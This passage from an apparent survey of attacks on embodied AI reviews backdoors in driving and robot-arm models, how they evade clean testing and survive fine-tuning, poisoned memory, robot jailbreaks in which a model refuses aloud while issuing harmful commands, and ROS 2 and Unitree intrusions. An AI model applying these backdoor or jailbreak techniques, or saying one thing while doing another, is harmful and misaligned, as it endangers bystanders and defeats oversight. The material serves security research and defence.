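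In the knowledge-trigger attack, an inspector who checked only the database would find nothing false. The entry also has little effect on a model without a backdoor. In Jiao and colleagues' tests of systems with a database, the trigger phrase changed the accuracy of such models by at most 6 percentage points. Deleting the entry removes one trigger but leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the attacker can write another entry about a different situation.

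*BadVLA* uses an image patch, a red mug or a red stick as its trigger. The attacker first trains the model's visual part to produce very different features when the trigger is in view, then trains the other parts on clean data only. Those parts never learn to handle the trigger's features, so they behave erratically when they receive them.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that is meant to make the robot perform a specific action rather than just fail. The attacker puts a physical object into some of the training demonstrations and links it to that action. Li and colleagues point out that when the robot is in use, the attacker only has to place the object in front of the camera and doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

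*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is working, shows both attacks on the same simulated task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. BadVLA makes the arm move away from the groceries, while GoBA makes it smoothly pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead. A person watching would probably take the first for a malfunction but might not notice anything wrong with the second.

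*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint angles from which a robot arm starts its task as the trigger, rather than a visible cue. The attacker poisons the recordings used for fine-tuning without knowing which model will be trained on them, and later, as a maintenance technician, sets the arm to the chosen starting position. Comparing the camera image with the joint sensors can expose some adversarial patches, but it would not help here because the arm really is in that position. The attack is black-box because the technician knows nothing about the model, but it requires access to the robot that a stranger would not have.

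*FlipVLA* (2026) plants a backdoor without any training. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and flips selected bits (ones and zeros) in its trained weights. The trigger is again an object in view. The first of Liu and colleagues' twelve questions is whether the attacker corrupted the training, fine-tuning or distribution of a model. If the attacker flips the bits in the robot's memory after installation, the literal answer is no, even though the attack corrupted the weights. Adding "or the stored weights of an installed model" to the question would cover this case.

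### Results with and without the trigger

The table gives each attack's success rate and the backdoored model's performance on clean tasks (those without the trigger). The figures in brackets are for a comparable model without a backdoor. BALD's two driving tests used HighwayEnv, a motorway simulator, and nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for robot arms.

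| Attack | Models and test | Success with the trigger | Success on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD, word | GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2; motorway | 100% | 97–100% (99–100%) |
| BALD, word | Same models; street scenes | 100% | 72–74% (70–74%) |
| BALD, scenario | Same models; motorway | 74–100% | 78–94% (99–100%) |
| BALD, scenario | Same models; street scenes | 36–86% | 64–70% (70–74%) |
| BALD, knowledge | Same models with a database; motorway | 95–100% | 98–100% (97–100%) |
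| BALD, knowledge | Same models with a database; street scenes | 35.5% | 66–80% (66–84%) |
| BadVLA | OpenVLA; LIBERO | 92–100% | 93–100% (95–98%) |
| GoBA | VLA | 97% | No loss reported |
| State Backdoor | Five models; real SO-101 arm | 90–98% | 79–97% (80–100%) |
| State Backdoor | Same five models; LIBERO | 43–90% | 46–90% (50–90%) |

The GoBA figures are the least certain in the table because they come from summaries. The 97% comes from *GoBA*, a summary on the website Failure First, and the finding that performance on clean inputs did not drop comes from a machine-generated summary of the paper.

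The knowledge trigger had a 35.5% success rate on street scenes because the robot retrieved the poisoned entry that often, and the attack succeeded every time it did. Retrieval was much more reliable on the motorway because the attackers had described a rare and very specific situation.

Scenario triggers were less precise. Jiao and colleagues summarize their success rates as above 65% and up to 90%, but the detailed results range from 36% to 100%. These backdoors also activated in 2 to 42% of scenes that resembled the trigger without matching it. PaLM2 on the motorway had both the highest rate of false activation and the highest success rate. A careful tester might well notice a car that misbehaves that often in similar scenes.

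BadVLA's "attack success rate" is not a share of trials. If $s_T$ and $s_C$ are the backdoored model's success rates with and without the trigger, and $b_T$ and $b_C$ are those of an ordinary model, the figure is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{s_T}{b_T}\right)\cdot\frac{s_C}{b_C}\right)$$

In one group of tasks, the robot failed every time the trigger was present. Its success rate on clean tasks was 95.0%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary model. The formula gives $1 \times 95.0/96.7$, or 98.2%. The result is below 100% because of the small loss on clean tasks, not because the trigger sometimes failed.

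Guo and colleagues count how often the robot fails when the trigger is present, including times when it would have failed anyway. On the longest simulated tasks, for example, ACT, one of their five models, failed 45.7% of the time with the trigger and 51.7% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect. The effect was clear on the real arm, where ACT failed to pick up and place a block in 98.3% of trials with the trigger and 21.4% of trials without it.

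Guo and colleagues also tested BadVLA on their real arm, where its triggers worked in 54 to 76% of trials. They attribute the difference to lighting, viewpoint and background, which change how an object looks but not the angle of a joint.

### Why good results on clean tasks do not rule out a backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually trains the model to pass the buyer's tests. A typical training objective has the form

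$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ measures errors on ordinary tasks, $L_{\text{trigger}}$ measures departures from the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A buyer's ordinary tests measure only the first term, which the attacker has already made small.

Testing for longer helps very little if the trigger is rare. If a share $p$ of test scenes contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If one scene in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger, such as an exact combination of six joint angles.

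A backdoored model may even be the most accurate one available. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to include a backdoor triggered by a word, its accuracy on the motorway tasks rose from 68.8% to 99.2%. A developer who compared the two models on clean tasks would choose the backdoored one.

A defence against one kind of trigger may not work against another. Jiao and colleagues tried removing the ten most unusual words from each prompt. This cut the success rate of word triggers from 100% to 24%, but accuracy on clean tasks fell from 74% to 64% and each answer took almost eight times as long. Scenario triggers still worked 76% of the time, down from 78%, because they contain no unusual words. Guo and colleagues compressed the camera images to destroy hidden patterns, but their joint-angle trigger still worked 86% of the time.

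### Survival through later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded VLA on recordings of their own robot, which changes the weights and might erase a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the visual parts and the language backbone 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions or take in the robot's joint readings. Their attack, INFUSE, plants the backdoor only in the parts that stay nearly the same.

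The team then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would, and calculated success with BadVLA's formula.

| Model and test | INFUSE after clean fine-tuning | BadVLA after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, another simulator | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real Franka arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

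INFUSE's advantage comes mostly from its choice of which parts of the model to backdoor. Planting the backdoor across the whole OpenVLA model gave an attack success rate of 42.2% after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and planting it only in the parts that change most gave 10.8%.

The result on the real arm is weaker than the 79.8% figure suggests. Without the trigger, the backdoored robot completed only 28.3% of its tasks, about the same as the ordinary model's 29.3%. With the trigger, it completed about 5%. The trigger clearly reduced performance, but a robot that fails about 70% of its tasks even without the trigger would not be put to work.

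*BadVLA* claims that its attack survives fine-tuning, which conflicts with these results. According to *INFUSE*, the BadVLA attack works only if the attacker can influence the customer's own fine-tuning, so the two papers may both be right about different situations. The INFUSE team ran the comparison and had an interest in BadVLA doing badly, so an independent test would be useful. In any case, a customer cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove an attack from a downloaded model.

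### Poisoned examples and memory

In many robots, the language model receives worked examples, notes from earlier tasks or retrieved documents along with each instruction. By altering this text, an attacker can affect every later task that uses it, without changing the model's weights. For example, a false note that a corridor is closed to people could make a warehouse robot drive too fast there for weeks, no matter who gives it instructions.

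Jiao and colleagues tested BadChain, an earlier attack that places malicious worked examples in the prompt and had succeeded more than 85% of the time on average in general reasoning tasks. It succeeded in only 6 to 48% of cases against models fine-tuned for driving. It succeeded in 20% of cases in a simulated household, but also cut the robot's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to 17%, which an owner would soon notice. The tested models date from 2022 and 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how much current robots rely on such examples.

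Liu and colleagues are right to give context and memory their own entry point, because poisoned context differs from the attacks on data, models and instructions that it can resemble. The model isn't trained on the poisoned text, so its weights still match the developer's original, and deleting the text ends the effect. The operator's instruction is also unchanged, and a worked example placed in the context doesn't order anything.

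Some stored text contains an order, such as to leave a door unlocked every evening. This resembles a prompt injection that takes effect repeatedly. The best label is still context and memory, with prompt injection as the mechanism, provided that the attacker wrote the text directly to the store and the robot did not save it from a sign.

Stored text can also become training data. If developers later fine-tune the model on the warehouse robot's own records, the model may learn to drive fast in that corridor, and deleting the note would not remove the behavior from its weights. The entry point is still the memory, the only component the attacker changed, but the propagation path now includes training.

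### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A robot controlled by a language model can refuse a harmful request aloud and still carry it out, because the model produces both a spoken reply and commands for the robot's body. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found cases in which the model's reply politely refused to attack a person but its commands included the movement for the attack.

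They define a jailbreak with two checks. $S_L$ is 1 if the robot's words are safe and 0 if they are not, and $S_A$ does the same for its actions. The robot has been jailbroken if

$$S_L \cdot S_A = 0$$

This correctly includes a robot that refuses and then acts. It also includes a robot that says something offensive and stays still, which is no worse than a chatbot doing the same. Recording the two values separately avoids this problem.

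A model can also agree to a harmful request but produce a plan that does not work, which is the reverse of pairing harmless words with harmful actions. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *POEX*. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), they found that many jailbreaks produced plans that looked harmful but called functions that did not exist, contained logical errors or required movements that the robot could not make. POEX therefore uses several model-based agents to check whether a plan can run, and RoboPAIR also includes such a check.

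| | The harmful action happens | The harmful action does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The robot refuses in words | A failure that a transcript of the conversation would hide | A real refusal |
| The robot agrees in words | A complete jailbreak | A plan that the robot cannot execute |

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) reports tests on a real robot in which 18 of 20 harmful instructions got past the safety checks, but the robot carried out only 12 of the tasks. The attack's success rate is 90% if researchers count the instructions that passed the checks, or 60% if they count the tasks the robot carried out.

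Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only speak to the robot, as any user might. They tested 277 harmful requests in three forms. The first sets the request in a role-play, and the second exploits the mismatch between words and commands. The third, "conceptual deception", rewords the request as steps that sound harmless but lead to the same result. The table shows how often two of the models produced harmful actions.

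| Model | Direct request | Role-play | Mismatch | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

Jailbreaks written for chatbots succeeded between 1% and 14% of the time on GPT-4-turbo, less often than direct requests. Zhang and colleagues explain that these prompts conflicted with the model's role as a robot assistant, so even a model that accepted the request stopped issuing commands. On two real robot arms, the researchers' own attacks succeeded in an average of 69% of trials, compared with 23% for direct requests.

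Their test of software that compares the model's words with its commands also shows why it helps to classify jailbreaks by how they work. On LLaVA, an open model, the software reduced the success rate of mismatch attacks from 36% to 21%, but that of conceptual deception fell only from 60% to 58%. This is expected because the words and commands agree in conceptual deception. The robot says it will perform the step and then performs it.

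A newer robot model has the same weakness. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2026 test by Yeke and colleagues on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, in which a defence called RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%. Even with RoboGuard, conceptual deception succeeded 94% of the time.

### The malicious owner

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* reviews jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection as separate types of attack, but the same words can be a jailbreak or a prompt injection depending on who gives them. An owner who persuades a robot to block a fire exit by calling the task a game has jailbroken the robot, while a stranger who leaves the same words on a note for the robot to read has used prompt injection.

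This test depends on whom the robot is supposed to obey. A museum guide robot takes requests from every visitor, so a visitor who talks it into something dangerous has jailbroken it. A household robot may be meant to obey only the residents. If it also obeys a guest, the guest is an unauthorized source, and the manufacturer should examine both how the robot identifies speakers and what it refuses to do.

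The hardest case is an owner who tells their robot to injure a guest, because the owner is both the authorized user and the attacker. Howard and Longstaff let the system's owner decide what is authorized, so their definition, read literally, does not count this as an attack. That result is clearly wrong because it ignores the harm to the guest.

The definition works again if it separates the right to set tasks from the right to change safety limits. The owner may decide whether the robot cleans the kitchen or fetches the post. The manufacturer and the law set limits on harming people, and buying the robot does not entitle the owner to remove them. The order to injure the guest goes beyond what the owner can authorize, so it counts as an attack. Its entry point is the user's instruction and its mechanism is a jailbreak. The record should also name the guest as the victim, because most classifications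 assume that the victim is the owner.

Passwords and voice recognition keep strangers out, but they do not stop an owner from misusing the robot, because the owner passes every check. The need for physical access, which Zhang and colleagues argue is a barrier to misuse, does not stop the owner either, who already has it. The robot therefore needs limits that its user cannot override, such as a controller that keeps a blade away from people whatever commands the model outputs.

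An owner whose robot runs an open-weight model onboard may not need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses. The entry point is then the model, although the attacker, the robot and the injury are the same as in the jailbreak. Better training in refusing harmful requests would help against the jailbreak but not against fine-tuning.

### Finding out what a model learned from

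An attacker can also extract information from a robot without corrupting it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies attackers who try to work out whether a particular recording, of either a single moment or a whole demonstration, was in a model's training data. The attacks worked well even when the attacker saw only the model's actions. The paper found no easy way to reduce the leak without making the robot worse at its tasks. It covers only fine-tuned models, because experiments on full pretraining cost too much.

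Attacks that reveal what a VLA was trained on can cause harm without changing how the robot moves. Developers train VLAs on recordings from homes and hospitals, so an attacker might learn that a certain patient was filmed.

Liu and colleagues' scheme doesn't classify this attack well. It defines an entry point as the place where information becomes untrustworthy, but here all the information stays correct. If the attacker gave the robot ordinary tasks and recorded its movements, answering the twelve questions would identify user instructions as the entry point, which would put the theft in the same class as a jailbreak. It makes more sense to list the training data as the target and note that the attacker read it without changing it. The impact is then disclosure, with no immediate physical effect.

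The theft can still help attackers prepare a physical attack. If they know which public collection of recordings a model was trained on, they can train a closer substitute or poison the next version of the collection. In that case, the theft belongs in the record of the later attack as the source of the attacker's knowledge.

Data owners may want to know who used their recordings without permission, and Guo and colleagues suggest planting a joint-angle backdoor in a dataset as a watermark. In their tests, it identified the correct starting position among several candidates 97.3% of the time on average. The dataset's owner authorized the change, so it may not be an attack under Howard and Longstaff's definition. But a developer who trains on the recordings in good faith gets a robot that behaves abnormally from one particular starting position, and a technician who happens to set the arm that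 way would not know the cause.

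## Attacks on software, networks and groups of robots

An attacker who controls the software around a learned model can move a robot without causing the model to make an error. A robot's programs pass messages to one another, and many robots also exchange data with cloud services, owners' apps, update servers and other machines. What an attacker gains depends on which of these connections they control.

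| Connection | What it carries | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging software on the robot | Sensor readings and movement commands | Control of the robot's movements; false readings for its other programs |
| Short-range wireless link | Set-up data and commands from an app | Control from nearby without touching the robot |
| Link to a cloud model | Observations going out, plans coming back | Replaced plans; advance knowledge of what the robot will do |
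| Login details and fleet console | Orders and settings for many robots | Control of every robot that the account manages |
| Update channel and software packages | New programs and models | Lasting control of each machine that installs them |
| Messages between machines | Reports of what each machine has seen or done | Influence over machines that the attacker never touched |

In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET says attackers rarely enter through the machine itself. Instead, they use stolen login details, cloud services, update channels and the fleet console, the program from which an operator manages many robots. One stolen console login may give control of a whole fleet, so attackers have more reason to target it than a single robot. ESET sells protection for such systems. Its figures, such as the 3,000 malicious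 add-ons it has blocked since March 2026, concern AI agents in general rather than robots.

Operators need the update channel to repair flaws, so they can't close it. Sending each update to a few robots first limits how many a malicious update can reach before somebody notices.

### Messages inside the robot

Many robots pass their internal messages through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2 is a collection of middleware and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A camera program publishes its images on a named channel called a topic, and any program that needs the images subscribes to that topic. Programs send movement commands the same way. In the first version of ROS, anyone whose computer could reach the robot's central directory of programs could read sensitive topics or publish commands.

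ROS 2's security layer, SROS 2, gives each program a certificate to prove its identity, encrypts messages and limits which topics a program may use. Developers have to switch it on, and *RIPA* says they commonly leave it off. An intruder on the robot's network may then be able to command it to move forward without knowing anything about its model.

*From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that protection depends not only on switching the security layer on, but also on the access policies developers write and how they configure the system. Some robots still run ROS 1 programs and connect them to ROS 2 through a bridge. An attacker can enter through the unprotected ROS 1 side and undo the security on the ROS 2 side.

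The security layer has also had flaws. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) described ROS 2's communication in a formal language and checked the description with a model checker, a program that searches for violations of stated rules. They found four vulnerabilities. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, reports that the same work found three design flaws, which let someone keep unauthorized access even with the security measures on.

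The survey also describes a 2025 demonstration in which a maliciously modified copy of SROS 2's tools stole credentials as a developer created them. An attacker with these credentials could pose as one of the robot's programs and send messages that the encryption would protect like genuine ones.

Published classifications place this theft differently. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in a survey of robots run by large general-purpose models, assign it to the "supporting ecosystem", a layer that covers both communication channels and software suppliers. Liu and colleagues separate communication channels from suppliers. Under their first question, which concerns corrupted distribution of a component, the theft would be a supply-chain attack, but their table lists middleware and network first. Supply chain is the better label for the entry point, since an engineer who inspected only the robot's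 network would leave the doctored tools in place.

### A robot arm with its security switched on

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a real Franka robot arm that was picking up and placing objects under ROS 2. The attacker got malicious code onto the arm's computer by hiding it in a third-party software package. The code ran with an ordinary user's permissions, and the attacker needed no stolen keys, administrator rights or physical access.

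SROS 2 protects messages as they travel between programs, but the code changed them before SROS 2 signed and encrypted them, so the forged messages carried valid credentials. An attack counted as successful if the arm performed unauthorized actions while the operator's display showed the normal task. The attack succeeded in all 100 runs with SROS 2 and all 100 runs without it.

Four detectors then tried to recognize the forged readings. The table shows how often the attack escaped each one.

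| What the detector checked | Attacks that escaped |
|---|---|
| Whether position, velocity and effort stayed within normal limits | 98% |
| Whether velocity matched the change in position | 100% |
| Whether the joints trembled together as they do in a real arm | 95% |
| Whether the readings changed over time as a model trained on real ones predicts | 87% |

Running all four together would not help much. Even if no two of them ever caught the same attack, the combined detection rate could be at most

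$$2\% + 0\% + 5\% + 13\% = 20\%$$

However, a person standing beside the arm would have noticed at once. Shen and colleagues assume that whoever checks the work has no independent view of the robot, which is plausible in a large warehouse but not at a shared workbench. They forged only a camera picture of the finished task and considered it impractical to fake live video from several viewpoints.

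An outsider would first have to get a malicious package installed. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made software bundles for ROS and found that those from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million downloads, about 10% of the total. Developers therefore install a good deal of software from little-known sources, though Shen and colleagues note that the figures do not show any of it to be malicious. They reported the weakness to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it and discussed it at a project committee meeting.

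The proposed remedy is for secure hardware at the sensor to sign each reading, together with a counter, as it is taken. Malicious software could then neither invent a reading nor replay an old one. Commands would remain unprotected, so the attacker could still make the arm move incorrectly, but the operator's display would now show it happening.

The model controlling the arm worked correctly throughout. It received false readings indicating that the task was on track, and the plans it continued to produce were sensible given those readings.

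### Traffic between a robot and a cloud model

A robot that relies on a cloud model sends its observations over a network and waits for instructions. Shaikh and colleagues, whose vacuum cleaner experiment was discussed earlier as a hard case for identifying the entry point, tested interception first in a simulated exchange on a computer, then in a tabletop version and finally on the physical robot. Their attacker, which they call grey-box, took over the motors, misled the user and got past the robot's safety rules.

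*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* classifies changes to the data and requests a robot sends as indirect prompt injection, and changes to the commands it receives in return as output manipulation.

The experiment used ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, which are all old by now. Their age matters for the two prompt injection scenarios but hardly affects the two in which the attacker replaced the model's output, since a newer model's command would be just as easy to replace on an unprotected link. The researchers tested only one vacuum cleaner, which they had modified themselves, so the experiment is poor evidence of how many commercial robots leave this link unprotected.

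Signing the messages would reveal changes made on the network but not changes made by malicious software on the robot. Such software can alter a message before it is signed or after it is verified, much as the smuggled code did on the Franka arm.

An attacker may also benefit from just listening. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the stream of replies from a cloud model reveals the robot's planned actions and mission strategy. A burglar who could read a security robot's plans would know when it was going to be at the other end of the building. Because the robot would still work as intended, the immediate impact is disclosure, and the burglary should be recorded as a later consequence.

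### Weaknesses in Unitree's robots

An outsider would first need a way to give commands to somebody else's Go2, a robot dog made by Unitree Robotics, in order to jailbreak it. UniPwn, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025, provided one.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* summarizes findings about a flaw in the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi set-up process of the Go2, B2, G1, R1 and H1 models. The process used built-in cryptographic keys and an authentication check that was easy to bypass, so anyone within radio range could gain complete control of the robot's computer. A compromised robot could then attack others nearby in the same way, allowing the attack to spread through a fleet without further action by the attacker.

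This attacker needs no knowledge of any learned model and only has to come within radio range. The entry point is the wireless link, which falls under middleware and network in the scheme of Liu and colleagues. The record should also give the software version and the date, because a maker can fix such a flaw with an update, though that update would not make the Go2 any harder to jailbreak by voice.

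Another 2025 finding was an undocumented remote access service in the Go1, an older robot dog. According to Recorded Future, attackers could use it to locate robots around the world and watch live camera images without a password. They could also take full control of any robot whose owner had kept the default login. Researchers called the service a "backdoor", but it is unrelated to the backdoors that attackers train into models. It gives access to the robot's computer, so testing the robot's model would not find it.

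Researchers wrote that the G1, a humanoid robot, sent data from its sensors and services to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. Recorded Future says in one place that the data potentially included sound and video, and in a caption that it did include them. The maker's own software sent the data, and nobody had broken into the robot. If the owner decides what is authorized, as Howard and Longstaff propose, the transfer was unauthorized. But an attack also requires intent, which regular transmission alone does not prove. The safest classification is disclosure, with the sender named and the intent marked as unknown.

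Attackers can also use a robot to reach other systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre titled *Humanoid robots as attack vectors*, and Recorded Future warns that a compromised robot can give an intruder lasting access to a company's internal network. Stolen files might be the only loss from such an attack, so a classification that recorded impact only as unsafe movement would miss it.

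### Demonstrations, accidents and real attacks

The UniPwn findings show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it. The same is true of the demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, which showed that voice commands and short-range radio could each be used to hijack a robot. The takeover could spread to nearby robots, including ones that nobody was using. The event should not be classified as a single attack on a single component, because the two routes have different entry points.

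*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a widely reported security failure from February 2026 that happened outside the laboratory. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was using an AI coding assistant to find a way to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a video game controller when he discovered that he had access to thousands of other people's machines. He had not meant to reach them, so this was not an attack, but an attacker with the same access could have reached far more robots than one who sticks patches on road signs.

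In one malicious case, reported by Recorded Future, a remote hacker made Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners shout obscenities and racial slurs. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* dates the first report of flaws in these machines to August 2024, when Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke presented their finding at the hacker conference DEF CON that an attacker could gain access to the camera and microphone. Their talk was a demonstration, but the abuse of people's vacuum cleaners was an attack on deployed robots. The attack's known effects were distress and a loss of privacy rather than injury.

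In a 2026 analysis, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future calls a major physical incident involving embodied AI "almost certain" within the next decade. The company has a commercial interest in such forecasts, but even it treats such an incident as still to come. The analysis also describes 100 hijacked humanoids in a munitions factory, an invented scenario that should not be counted as an incident.

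### False data between vehicles

Cars can share what their sensors detect, so that one car can learn about a pedestrian hidden from it by a parked lorry. A dishonest participant can report a car that isn't there, which may make others brake hard, or send data that makes a real obstacle seem to disappear. These attacks can work even when the receiving car's own sensors and software work correctly.

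A digital signature shows which car sent a report but not whether the report is true. The receiver can compare reports instead. Suppose that $n$ cars can all see the same stretch of road, that at most $f$ of them lie and that the honest ones see correctly. A majority vote then gives the right answer if

$$n > 2f$$

A majority vote among three cars is enough to overrule one of them that sends false reports. But a pedestrian behind a lorry may be visible to only one car, so $n = 1$ and no other car can contradict a false report. Shared reports are most useful in such cases, which are also where they are hardest to check.

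Limiting what a stranger's report can make a car do, as suggested for roadside text, would help here too. The report could slow the car down but never make it ignore an obstacle that its own sensors detect.

### Compromise that spreads between robots

Robots controlled by language models can pass on false information in ordinary sentences. A warehouse robot might tell another that an aisle is empty, and the second robot's model may give that message as much weight as data from its own camera. Liu and colleagues list four attack records in this category, and researchers tested at least three of them in simulation. One is InfectBot, a 2026 study of how unsafe actions spread through a team after an attacker compromises one robot. Another, *When Prompts Control Robots*, found that a prompt injection from the surroundings can start this kind of spread.

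The entry point depends on whether the record describes one robot or the whole team. For a robot deceived by a compromised teammate, the entry point is the teammate's message. For the team, it is wherever the attacker reached the first robot, perhaps through a sign on the wall. Liu and colleagues label InfectBot only as robot-to-robot communication, which presupposes that one robot is already compromised. If the attack began with a sign, a record of the whole attack would list the sign as the entry point and the messages between robots as the propagation path.

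Liu and colleagues want benchmarks to measure how far a compromise travels. A simple calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose that each compromised robot misleads $r$ others on average in a large fleet. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first robot, is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If each deceived robot deceives two others on average ($r = 2$), the false message keeps spreading until few undeceived robots are left. A check that stops three out of four false messages lowers $r$ to 0.5, and the expected total falls to two robots, including the first. An imperfect check can therefore contain an outbreak, even if it looks unimpressive when tested on one pair of robots.

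Researchers have proposed several such checks. One design keeps the context of each robot's language model separate, so that hostile text in one does not directly contaminate the rest. Another verifies who made a claim and looks for independent evidence before a robot acts on it. Neither would stop UniPwn from spreading by radio, because the first robot takes over the second one's computer without needing it to accept any claim.

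### Whether a takeover is an attack on embodied AI

Suppose someone takes over a Go2 by radio and steers it into a passer-by while its language model is idle, waiting for a command. The attacker has harmed a person with a robot that contains AI, but the AI played no part in the attack.

The radio takeover can reasonably be called an ordinary intrusion. The same attack would work on a remote-controlled crane, and the remedy is better authentication, not a better model. Counting every such intrusion would also add a large literature on conventional robot security, which might make the studies of learned models hard to find. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the environment in which the vehicle operates, and they limit their scope to attacks on learned components. The radio takeover meets neither condition. They apply their definition loosely,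 since six of their 21 papers cover attacks that alter data inside the vehicle, but in those attacks a learned model still receives the false data and errs.

People who protect robots have to consider software and network attacks because an attacker will choose the easiest way in. A developer whose list of threats covered only the model might spend a year on adversarial patches and leave the Bluetooth link open. Liu and colleagues therefore include a few studies of such attacks in their collection, even if those studies don't focus on a large model. They also argue that large models make old intrusions more serious, because a false message that once misled a single control program may now reach a language model as text and influence an entire plan.

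One way to test the disagreement is to ask whether the attack would still work if the same machine ran a conventional program instead of the learned model.

| Attack | What the learned model did | Would it work without a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio takeover of a Unitree robot | Nothing | Yes |
| Forged messages on the secured arm | Planned correctly from false readings | Yes |
| Command replaced on its way from the cloud | Decided correctly | Yes |
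| Hostile text added on its way to the cloud | Followed the text | No |
| False satellite signals sent to a drone | Nothing, or planned from a false position | Yes |

The test separates the cases neatly, but few people would want the resulting classification. It would exclude satellite spoofing, which surveys of attacks on drones and autonomous vehicles routinely include, and it would split the vacuum cleaner experiment in two, although the attacker stayed at the same point on the network throughout.

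The dispute mostly disappears if the target is defined as the whole machine. An embodied AI system is a robot, including its motors and network connections, so the radio takeover is an attack on an embodied AI system even though it doesn't attack the AI itself. A record can include both facts if it has a separate entry for the model's part in the attack, with values such as "erred", "misled by false data", "bypassed" and "unknown". Anyone studying only the weaknesses of learned models can then filter out the attacks marked "bypassed".

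The entry also helps in choosing defences. In Computer Weekly, Janosik recommends that fixed rules outside the model control emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits. These rules work whatever caused a dangerous command, but they are much weaker against an intruder who fully controls the computer they run on. Recorded Future reports that researchers bypassed a Unitree humanoid's normal controller after about a minute, so a robot of this kind needs an emergency stop on separate hardware.

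UN Regulation 155, which sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of road vehicles, groups threats by channel and asset. The groups include back-end servers, communication channels, update procedures, external connections, and the vehicle's data and code. An engineer can easily classify a stolen server login or a malicious update without deciding whether a learned model erred.

Attacks on perception fit the regulation's groups less well. A patch on a stop sign, for example, uses none of the car's connections and changes nothing stored in the car. The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues has a clear place for the patch but none for the stolen login. A carmaker could cover both attacks by using the regulation's groups for the channel and adding the entry for the model's part. Use of the list would be voluntary for makers of household robots and drones, since the regulation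 applies only to road vehicles.

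## Impact: from a model's error to physical harm

A self-driving car can miss a stop sign in several camera images and still stop at the line. The model's output passes through the tracker, planner and brakes before it affects the car's movement, so an error in that output may not change what the car does.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use "model-level failure" for a fault in a learned model's output, such as a wrong label or an increased delay, and "system-level failure" for a departure of the whole vehicle from its functional or safety requirements. If a car misses a stop sign and drives over the stop line, missing the sign is the model-level failure and crossing the line is the system-level failure. A system-level failure does not always cause physical harm, since the junction may be empty.

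### How a car absorbs a missed stop sign

The detector looks for the sign in every camera image, and a tracker links the detections over time. The tracker starts a track once the detector has found the sign in $H$ consecutive images and deletes the track after $R$ consecutive misses. The planner uses the tracks, so the car keeps preparing to stop as long as the sign's track exists.

If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of the next $R$ images is $q^R$. Baidu Apollo's tracker deletes a track after $R = 6$ consecutive misses. An attack that hides the sign in 60% of images has about a 5% chance of erasing the track over six given images, while one that hides it in 95% has a 74% chance. With $R = 40$, which some researchers use, even the stronger attack has only a 13% chance. Real misses are not independent,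 because consecutive images look alike, but the calculation shows why a detector can fail often without the car failing.

Braking sets another limit. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², this is about 15 metres. Hiding the sign only after the car has come closer than that achieves little, because the car has already started to brake. The attacker needs the car to reach that distance with no track of the sign.

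### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

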